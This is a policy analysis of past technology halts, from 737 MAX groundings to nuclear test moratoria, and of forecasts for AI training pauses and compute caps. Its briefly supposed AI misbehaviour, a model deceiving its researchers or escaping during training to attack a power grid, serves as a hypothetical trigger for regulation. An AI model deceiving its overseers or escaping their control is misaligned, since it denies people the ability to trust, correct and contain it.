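The issue came back after the Covid-19 pandemic. An executive order suspended funding again in May 2025, and a policy of July 2026 bans federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Projects that might fall into this category can still get funding after a stricter review (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*). The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks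 (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). A pause that ends with a review can leave rules and arguments that support a stricter limit years later.

### Regulators and courts

The Boeing 737 MAX kept flying after its first crash, which killed 189 people off Indonesia in October 2018. The Federal Aviation Administration then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency warned pilots and let Boeing work on new software. A second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. China grounded the plane the next day, and the United States did so on 13 March, after most other countries.

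The grounding of the 737 MAX applied only to flights, so Boeing kept building the aircraft until January 2020 and stored about 400 that it could not deliver. A ban on releasing new AI models would similarly let developers keep training them and build up a stock of unreleased models. The comparison with a ban on training is weaker because an airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers. Regulators only had to withdraw that permission, while no American agency licenses training runs.

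Licensing also made the response to Three Mile Island possible. After the accident in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences while it wrote new safety requirements, though most existing reactors kept running. The commission granted a low-power licence in February 1980 and a full-power licence that August. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island was not allowed to restart until October 1985, six and a half years after the accident.

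After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the United States did not approve construction of another nuclear plant until 2012, which ended a gap of 34 years, according to a report cited in *What will be AI's Challenger disaster* (2025). Companies still finished dozens of reactors that they had already ordered, and the number in operation rose from about 70 to 112 by 1990. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI, therefore overstates the halt in a thought experiment where someone in 1978 is told that the country will build no new nuclear plants until 2023. People often blame the accident for the end of nuclear construction, but slow growth in demand and rising costs had already led power companies to cancel many orders before it. A compute cap that spared existing models would resemble the licensing pause, although demand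 for AI is growing quickly.

Regulators often stop one organisation and let the rest of the field continue. Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died in September 1999 in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The Food and Drug Administration stopped the trial. In January 2000, after finding serious lapses, it suspended all human trials at the institute that had run it. The university later barred the institute from running more human trials. Many gene therapy trials continued elsewhere, though investors and volunteers became more cautious.

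In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about six metres in San Francisco after another vehicle knocked her into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. General Motors gave up on the business in December 2024, while Cruise's rival Waymo expanded.

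Cruise is probably the closest commercial match among the eight cases, and a government could treat one reckless AI developer the same way. Both industries have a few well-funded companies with rapidly improving software and investors who expect huge profits. But the state could stop Cruise because its cars needed permits to use public roads. Halting one AI developer would also do little to slow the frontier if its rivals were only a few months behind.

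The drilling moratorium is a better guide to what might happen if a president tried to stop a whole industry. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. On 28 May, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt that affected 33 rigs. Companies that served the rigs sued, and on 22 June a federal judge blocked the order because the department had not explained why one rig's failure justified stopping all the others. The department issued a new order with a fuller explanation three weeks later, then lifted it in October.

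The companies won in court but could not resume drilling, because they still needed a permit for each well. The government did not approve the first comparable permit until the end of February 2011. An AI developer that won a similar case could start training the next day, because it would not need anyone's approval. Officials who wanted to halt every developer would also have to explain why one company's accident showed that the others were unsafe, which should be easier if the fault lay in a method they all used.

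### Rival governments

The nuclear test moratorium most resembles a pause in AI training by the United States and China. Public fear of fallout had grown since 1954, when an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and one of them died. In November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a treaty. They had no formal agreement and no inspectors in one another's countries, but a large explosion in the air was easy to detect from abroad.

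The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing its decision. It carried out more than 50 tests in little over two months, including the largest explosion ever made by people. It must have prepared much of this series while the moratorium was in force. The United States held an underground test within two weeks, but was not ready to test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. In 1963, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground.

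The moratorium shows that rivals can stop nuclear testing for nearly three years without trusting each other. But a training run in an ordinary data centre is much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, so a similar pause in AI would need the inspections that its supporters propose. The moratorium ended with a burst of Soviet tests, and an AI pause might end with a similar burst of training if developers spent it preparing to race.

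*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by AI Impacts, looked for sudden catch-up after a pause in several hundred graphs of technological progress. It found only one reasonably close case: the land speed record, which barely rose between 1939 and 1963, then climbed quickly once car builders could buy jet engines developed for aircraft. The study concludes that AI progress would probably resume at a similar or slower pace, partly because a ban would drive away investors and reduce demand for chips. This is somewhat reassuring, but the graphs mostly track cost and performance, so they would miss a rush of weapons tests after a pause. Demand for chips might also persist during a cap on training if companies still needed them to run existing models.

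### How often accidents lead to a halt

These eight cases are famous because work stopped, so they cannot show how often accidents stop work. Airliner crashes are much better evidence, because investigators record nearly all of them. Boeing's yearly statistical summary counts more than 600 fatal accidents involving large Western-built jets since 1959. American or European regulators grounded an entire aircraft type after about four of these accidents: the DC-10 in 1979, Concorde in 2000, the 737 MAX in 2019 and the MD-11 in 2025.

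4 ÷ 600 ≈ 0.7%

The Jeffreys prior, also used for the AI incidents, gives a 95% range of 0.2% to 1.6%. This range is probably too low for accidents that cast doubt on the technology itself. Many crashes result from pilot error, bad weather or sabotage, and grounding the aircraft type would not prevent more of them. If one fatal crash in ten raised serious doubts about the aircraft's design, the grounding rate among those crashes would be about 7%. The one in ten is only an illustration, but groundings are uncommon even under a generous assumption.

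Offshore drilling had a similar record before the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. Its regulator at the time counted 39 blowouts, or uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas, at American offshore wells from 1992 to 2006. None led to a general moratorium. Deepwater Horizon was different because it killed 11 people and spilled oil for nearly three months while millions watched on television.

A very large disaster is more likely to cause a halt, but countries can react differently, and most of the industry may keep operating. About 30 countries had nuclear power when the Fukushima accident began in March 2011. Japan gradually shut down all its reactors, and Germany quickly closed eight of its 17. China paused approvals of new plants for about a year and a half. Most countries ordered safety checks and kept their reactors running.

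Smaller halts are much more common. A hospital may suspend one clinical trial after a death, and an airline may ground its own planes for checks. The partial halts by two of the four AI developers are of this kind. They are poor evidence that governments would stop the whole industry after a similar incident, and the record of crashes and blowouts suggests that an industry-wide halt is much less likely.

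The count of accidents is less reliable where companies or researchers report their own, and the count of AI incidents has this weakness. After Gelsinger's death, officials asked researchers about past problems in gene therapy trials that used the same type of virus. They learned of 691 serious adverse events, of which researchers had reported only 39 promptly, although the rules required immediate reports.

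### Surveys of abandoned technologies

Some researchers have looked beyond accidents for technologies that people deliberately delayed or abandoned. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes dozens in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) and elsewhere mentions a longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which need further study. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that spread radioactive dust, and a plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

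Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that governments built and forget those that were only planned. They may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. This is a fair point, but the list of 160 cases could also lead people to overestimate restraint. Some of the projects probably ended because they were expensive or impractical, and Maas acknowledges that the reasons are hard to separate. The list also omits the technologies that people pursued despite the risks, so it can't show how often restraint occurs.

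For nuclear weapons, the share of programmes that ended can be estimated. Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, and says that most ended. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. If each programme belonged to a different country, then 22 of 31 or 29 of 38, roughly three quarters, left no lasting arsenal. However, many of those countries had only considered a weapon, and several relied on American protection instead. The countries that led the nuclear race did not stop, so the figure is more relevant to countries thinking about entering an AI race than to the United States or China.

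AI Impacts uses a stricter test, looking for cases where someone had a strong incentive to use a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contains three cases the group has investigated and 11 more it considers plausible. The three are geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Each could have brought enormous benefits. AI Impacts estimates the annual value of geoengineering alone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion by mid-century.

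The sums are weaker evidence of restraint than they look. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* acknowledges that most of the benefits would have gone to society as a whole, so no company was giving up a trillion dollars. AI developers expect to collect much more of the value themselves. AI Impacts calls uncertainty about who would gain the biggest reason to doubt its cases.

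In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison spent a few hours on each of six cases in which protesters may have helped to restrain a technology, and estimated how much the protests raised the chance of that outcome. The estimates were 30 to 50 percentage points for Europe's halt to new approvals of genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and 10 to 30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out. These are one person's judgements, and they don't cover protests that failed, because Harrison chose cases where restraint happened.

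The European crops are still an interesting comparison because the companies had strong commercial incentives and no disaster had occurred. A reader objected that none of the six industries could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, as AI companies might. Harrison replied that Germany's power companies stood to gain about €73 billion from keeping their reactors open longer, and still lost. But European shoppers could easily buy other food, and Germany could burn more coal and gas.

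### What separates long halts from short ones

Five conditions could affect how long a halt lasts. The ratings below are rough, and eight hand-picked cases are too few for a statistical test.

| Halt | Permission needed to resume | Identifiable victims | Few actors | Ready substitutes | Strong foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 7 months | No | No | Fairly few | Yes | No |
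| Drilling, 9 months to first permit | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reactor licences, 17 months | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| 737 MAX, 20 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear tests, 34 months | No | A few | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Gain-of-function, 38 months | Yes, for funding | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Gene therapy institute, never resumed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cruise, never resumed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
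| Frontier AI training | No | Not yet | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The length of a halt seems to depend most on whether work needs official permission to resume. When a licensing body already exists, work stays stopped until officials approve it, and they have good reason to be slow because, as AI Impacts points out, regulators are blamed if they approve something harmful but get little credit if it goes well. The effect was especially strong at Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor and in the Gulf of Mexico after the drilling moratorium ended. The United States has no such regulator for frontier training, so a halt there would probably be short unless Congress created a regulator or the companies chose to continue the halt.

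Identifiable victims help start a halt, but they do not clearly prolong it. The pause on gain-of-function funding lasted more than three years, though no one had died. Regulators grounded the DC-10 for only five weeks after a crash that killed 273 people, because they soon traced the failure to damage during maintenance. In 2013 they grounded the Boeing 787 for about three months over battery failures that killed nobody. The time needed to find and fix the fault explains how long these halts lasted better than the number of deaths does.

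Halts in AI may follow a similar pattern. A company that can trace a problem to a badly designed training environment will usually fix it in weeks. A halt could last much longer if researchers found that models were deceiving them but did not know why, because nobody would know what to fix. A vague condition for resuming also prolongs a halt, as happened with the gain-of-function pause.

A halt is easier to organise and monitor when it covers few organisations. Frontier training involves fewer than drilling or nuclear power did, since only a few companies can afford the largest runs. But the organisations also need to be weak enough to accept the halt. The researchers on 21 virus projects had little political power, and the University of Pennsylvania's gene therapy institute could not fight a federal agency for long. AI companies have more money than any of the organisations in the table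 except governments.

A halt disrupts people outside the halted company less when they have substitutes. Airlines could fly older planes while the 737 MAX was grounded, and people in San Francisco could take taxis or Waymo when Cruise was suspended. During a training pause, people could keep using existing models, so a pause would be much easier to bear than a ban on AI, though investors in better models would have no such substitute.

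The effect of foreign competition on halts is harder to judge. Boeing had a strong European rival, yet the 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months because passengers, airlines and foreign regulators all had to accept the repair. Safety was part of what Boeing was selling. If customers came to see safety as part of what they were buying in a frontier model, competition could even support a halt. Military rivalry is different because a government may want a weapon that everyone else considers dangerous.

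The Baruch Plan of 1946, the first attempt to control nuclear weapons, failed partly because the United States would have kept its atomic bombs until an international system of control was in place. The Soviet Union refused those terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the argument that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Chinese state media have made a similar objection to Amodei's plan. The review also notes that new technologies can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, as happened just after the Second World War, though most of these proposals fail.

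An agreement also needs a way to catch cheating. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect a month later. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The nuclear powers, by contrast, could watch for one another's explosions, and their much less formal testing moratorium held until one of them openly ended it.

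### Whether any past technology is comparable

A sceptic could reject all these comparisons because no earlier technology promised as much as AI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that "proliferation is the default" for technologies with so many uses. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers AI that could raise economic output tenfold and finds very few precedents for regulating anything similar. The closest may be England's failed attempt to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution from spreading abroad.

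Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting certain machines to keep the profits at home. It did not try to stop its own factories from using the machines, and other countries had good reason to copy them. The episode shows the risk of relying on export controls to preserve a lead, but it is weaker evidence about a joint pause by countries that all fear the same technology.

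The paper accepts that regulation could postpone AI's economic effects, but argues that there is no good reason to expect a delay of several decades. This fits the halts above, most of which lasted between seven months and a little over three years. Supporters of a short pause can therefore accept much of the sceptic's argument, which is a stronger objection to a ban lasting decades.

Maas, who is more hopeful about restraint, also sees important differences between AI and earlier technologies. Governments found it easier to abandon projects that took many years and earned nothing before completion, or that belonged to a single institution. AI companies earn money from each new model and compete with one another. In 2022, Maas also thought AI lacked the public hostility that had helped stop some earlier technologies. That has since changed, and almost two thirds of Americans now think AI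 is moving too fast.

It is easy to choose a single analogy to suit an argument. Supporters of a pause often cite Asilomar, while opponents prefer the steam engine. RAND instead compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and looked for differences as well as similarities. It also helps to compare particular parts of a halt, which does not require AI to be as valuable as oil or as dangerous as a virus. A court can ask for the same kind of explanation whether an order stops drilling or training, and an official who may be blamed for an approval has the same reason to delay it in either field.

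The comparison is least useful for judging whether a halt would come early enough. Aviation became safer because investigators could learn from each crash, and the damage from one crash was limited. AI Impacts notes that the risks of nuclear power grow roughly with the number of plants, while one very capable AI system might threaten the whole world. If so, rules for AI that worked as well as those for nuclear power would still not be enough.

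## Forecasts of a legal limit or a pause

Published forecasts of the probability of a limit on AI training or compute range from 0.1% to about 40%. Their deadlines range from a few weeks to more than two decades away, and they differ in what counts as a limit. A forecast therefore means little without its deadline and its resolution rule, which defines how the question is decided as yes or no.

### The 2023 workshop

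In spring 2023, soon after publishing its letter calling for a six-month pause, the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop with the forecasting website Metaculus. About 20 professional forecasters and AI specialists took part. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) gives their median answers. On average, five or six people answered each question, so one person could shift a median noticeably.

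The forecasters gave a 15% chance of compute restrictions by 2027. They gave a 10% chance of US restrictions by 2025, rising to 30% if a "moderate" AI catastrophe came first, because such a warning could win support for policies that had seemed too extreme. The 2025 deadline passed without a restriction, and the 2027 deadline is less than four weeks away.

Aldred defines a moderate catastrophe as a disaster, or several within 30 days, that leads a senior official of the United States, Britain, France, Russia or China to express concern in public. One cabinet member or foreign minister is enough. The definition sets no minimum for deaths or damage, which helps explain why participants gave it an 80% chance by 2030. They gave only a 2% chance to a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity.

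Whether the events of 2026 met this definition depends on what counts as a "disaster". Officials were certainly concerned, and the commerce secretary, a cabinet member, restricted two Claude models in June, but this was before any known harm. The Hugging Face break-in in July is a better candidate because it did damage, though mainly to one company. If it counts, the forecasters' warning shot has happened, and no compute limit has followed in the four and a half months since. Otherwise, their 30% forecast remains untested.

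The workshop's answers also fit together poorly. Suppose the risk of a moderate catastrophe was the same every year and added up to 80% by 2030. The chance of one before 2025 would then have been about a third. If the 10% figure applied when no catastrophe had happened, the overall chance of restrictions by 2025 was:

(1/3 × 30%) + (2/3 × 10%) ≈ 17%

That is higher than the 15% for 2027, although the later deadline allows two more years. Different small groups answered different questions, so nobody may have noticed the difference.

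Participants gave only a 15% chance to a milder measure, mandatory reporting of large training runs by 2026, which Executive Order 14110 introduced about five months later. They gave a 50% chance to three of the largest developers issuing a joint statement before 2027 that promised to constrain development or deployment. This arguably happened in Seoul in May 2024, when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below limits they would set themselves.

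### Forecasts of American law

In May 2023, Metaculus opened *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023), a question on whether the US would limit how much compute people or companies could have before 2026. By December 2024, its 80 forecasters gave this a 0.1% chance, and Metaculus later resolved the question as No. The question was about owning hardware rather than training models. According to the background text of Manifold's question of the same title, worries about cryptography or cryptocurrency could also lead to a restriction. The question might therefore have counted a limit on crypto miners but not a cap on the size of each training run.

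Manifold, where people bet with play money, also had a question about legal restrictions on large training runs by January 2025. It resolved as No while Executive Order 14110 still required developers to report some training runs, so that duty did not count as a restriction.

The Forecasting Initiative at RAND, a research organisation, asked its forecasters about a much wider set of laws. *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* would resolve as "yes" only if Congress passed a law before 2026 with binding rules aimed specifically at AI, such as safety standards or banned uses. Executive orders, research funding and rules for technology in general did not count. The final forecast was 1%, and no such law passed.

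On Kalshi and Polymarket, people bet real money on contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 25 cents implies a chance of roughly 25%. Kalshi's *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?* covered any 2025 law that regulated AI, for example by limiting how companies could train or use it. The contract cost 25 cents around the spring of 2025 and one cent by December, according to Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*. Between those dates, Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The contract stayed open, so that law did not count as regulating AI.

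Polymarket's contract for a law before 2027 pays out if a bill with any one of four kinds of provision becomes federal law. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* reproduces the rule:

- a ban on creating or releasing particular AI systems
- a limit on training, such as a maximum number of parameters or less access to training data
- a ban on using AI for certain purposes, such as dealing with customers
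- a requirement for human oversight

The price was 9% on 3 June 2026. The contract could pay out under its second item for a compute cap, but also for a copyright law that kept some books out of training data. The price is therefore at most an upper bound on the chance that Congress would enact a cap by the deadline. As an illustration, if one in 20 of the laws that could trigger the contract were a compute cap, a price of 9% would imply a 0.45% chance of a cap. The price does not bound the chance of a cap imposed by executive order, because the contract requires an act of Congress.

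The price is only a rough upper bound. The same contract stood at 30% on 18 May, about two weeks earlier. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* listed only $1,900 of liquidity (the money available to trade against) that day, so a fairly small bet could have moved the price a long way.

Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* separates the kinds of law. In October 2025, its 21 traders gave these chances for a law before 3 January 2027:

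| Type of federal law | Chance |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on deepfakes of real people | 43% |
| Different rules for different categories of risk | 29% |
| More liability for harm caused by AI | 23% |
| Restrictions on training with copyrighted material | 20% |
| Restrictions on models above a certain size or amount of compute | 13% |

The last row comes closest to a cap, but "restrictions" could include a duty to test large models before release, so 13% is also an upper bound on the chance of a cap. No bill is close to a vote, so most of these questions will probably resolve as No within weeks.

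### Bets on a pause by a company

The rules for company pauses vary just as much, and the halts of 2026 count under some of them but not others. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* sets a very low bar. It pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind pauses development or training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. The pause can be of any length. The price was 10% on 3 June 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?*

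OpenAI's two-week halt to some reinforcement learning that summer seems to meet Kalshi's rule. Anthropic's delay to pretraining might too, since the rule requires a safety reason but no incident. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* quotes Amodei saying the company acted "to ensure higher safety standards". Someone could object that a company cannot pause a run it has not started. Longterm Wiki's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* says traders had already complained about this kind of ambiguity, because companies often delay models for safety without calling it a pause.

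A stricter Metaculus question would resolve yes only if OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announced before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size. In May 2025, traders on Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause* put the chance at 12%. No company announced such a pause by the deadline. The halts of 2026 would not have counted, because they affected only particular runs and tasks.

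24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported in October 2026 that Polymarket traders gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month. The article treats this as a warning to investors in chips and data centres. But Anthropic's securities filing that month disclosed a delay to pretraining that did not noticeably disrupt chips or data centres. Traders may give a "pause" high odds only because they expect a small one.

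### How the forecasts scored

The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Date | Chance | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting of large training runs by 2026 (workshop) | May 2023 | 15% | Yes | 0.72 |
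| US compute restrictions by 2025, without a moderate catastrophe (workshop) | May 2023 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| US limits on compute ownership before 2026 (Metaculus) | December 2024 | 0.1% | No | Under 0.001 |
| Law regulating AI in 2025 (Kalshi) | Spring 2025 | 25% | No | 0.06 |
| A developer announces a pause of all large runs before 2026 (Manifold) | May 2025 | 12% | No | 0.01 |
| Binding AI law before 2026 (RAND) | Final forecast | 1% | No | Under 0.001 |
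| A company pauses any training or research before 2027 (Kalshi) | June 2026 | 10% | Yes, on the rule's wording | 0.81 |

The average is 0.23, barely better than answering 50% every time. Nearly all of it comes from two forecasts that each put a low probability on a mild step that soon followed. If the last row counted as a No, the average would fall to 0.12.

The forecasters were right that the stricter measures would not happen, but this is weak evidence of skill. A forecast of 5% would have earned a Brier score of 0.0025, only slightly worse than the 0.0001 for RAND's 1%, even though it put the risk five times higher. It would take hundreds of similar questions to show which forecaster was better. Late forecasts are also easier, since a bill that has not reached a vote by December is very unlikely to pass that year.

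### Longer-range forecasts

The highest forecast for a US compute restriction, about 40%, is for one before 2050. Metaculus' *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?* (2022) had a median of 41.9% in December 2024, with the middle half of its 101 forecasters between 22% and 60%. The median had barely changed eighteen months later. More recent questions on international limits have much earlier deadlines. To make the forecasts comparable, the last column below gives the constant yearly chance that would produce each one.

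| Question | Forecast date | Participants | Forecast | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US compute capacity restrictions before 2050 (Metaculus) | June 2026 | 106 | 39.9% | 2.1% |
| US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 (Metaculus) | June 2026 | 144 | 9% | 3.6% |
| International moratorium on frontier AGI by the end of 2033 (Manifold) | March 2026 | 9 | 23% | 3.3% |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The moratorium would need serious enforcement, while an agreement to limit frontier AI could be much looser, so their similar yearly chances are odd. Only nine people traded on the moratorium question, so its figure deserves little weight.

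The 2050 forecast also conflicts with another on the same site. In Metaculus' *Human/Machine Intelligence Parity by 2040?*, 52 forecasters gave US compute restrictions a 30% chance if AI matched human intelligence by 2040 and 15% if it did not. Together these imply an overall chance between 15% and 30%, but the 2050 forecast is almost 40%. Different people answered the two questions, perhaps at different times, so the gap gives a rough idea of how uncertain such distant forecasts are.

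Forecasters think milder rules are much more likely than a legal limit or a pause. In September 2025, they put the chance of mandatory safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, by law, regulation or executive order, at 35%, according to a related question listed with Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025).

### A worked estimate

None of these questions asks directly whether the United States will limit frontier training before President Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. One way to estimate this is to multiply four chances:

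P(limit) = P(trigger) × P(action) × P(training) × P(courts)

Each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. The trigger is an AI incident that kills at least 100 people or causes at least $10 billion of damage, a much higher threshold than the workshop's. Action means Congress or the president responds by imposing a binding rule on frontier developers. The third probability is that the rule forbids or suspends some training at every frontier developer, and the fourth is that the rule then survives in court for at least six months. The values below are illustrative.

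| Step | Middle value | Plausible range | Result across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A severe trigger | 30% | 15% to 60% | 0.9% to 3.6% |
| Congress or the president acts | 50% | 30% to 80% | 1.1% to 2.9% |
| The action limits training | 20% | 5% to 50% | 0.5% to 4.5% |
| The limit survives in court | 60% | 40% to 90% | 1.2% to 2.7% |

The middle values give:

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.8%

With every value at its lowest, the result is 0.09%. With every value at its highest, it is 22%.

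Doubling any one factor doubles the result, so the result depends most on the factor whose plausible values differ by the largest ratio, which here is the third, the probability that the action limits training. None of the main federal actions since 2023 has capped training, most voters prefer guardrails to a ban, and aviation regulators rarely ground a whole aircraft type after a crash. These are reasons to estimate a low probability, but a bill that includes a training pause is already in Congress, and a frightening enough incident could persuade more members to vote for it.

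Anyone who counts only a compute cap should use a lower third value than someone who also counts the compute shares proposed by the AI Futures Project. The government would adjust these shares as it measured models' capabilities, and they could slow training sharply without a limit in FLOP.

The 60% chance that a limit survives in court is an average across limits set by Congress and by executive order. It would be 60% if, for example, half of the limits came from Congress and had a 90% chance of surviving, and half came from executive orders and had a 30% chance. Using 90% for a clear statute would raise the final estimate by half, to 2.7%.

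A single value for each step can hide how much the size of the disaster matters. Suppose the 30% chance of a trigger consists of 25% for a serious incident and 5% for a far worse one that kills thousands of people:

| Worst incident | Chance | Action | Limits training | Survives in court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 25% | 45% | 10% | 60% | 0.7% |
| Far worse | 5% | 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.6% |

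The total is about 2.3%, and the far worse incident accounts for 70% of it despite being five times less likely. A government could also act without any disaster. If the chance of a lasting limit were 1% when no disaster occurs, the total would rise by 0.7 percentage points to about 3%. Assuming a constant rate, Metaculus' 2050 forecast implies 4.5% over the same period, but that forecast covers restrictions on compute ownership from any motive.

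The cause of an incident could matter as much as its size. If criminals used a public model to attack a power grid, officials would probably first regulate access to models and the safeguards on them. If a model escaped during training and did the same damage, halting training would be the obvious response, and the third factor could be well above 20%.
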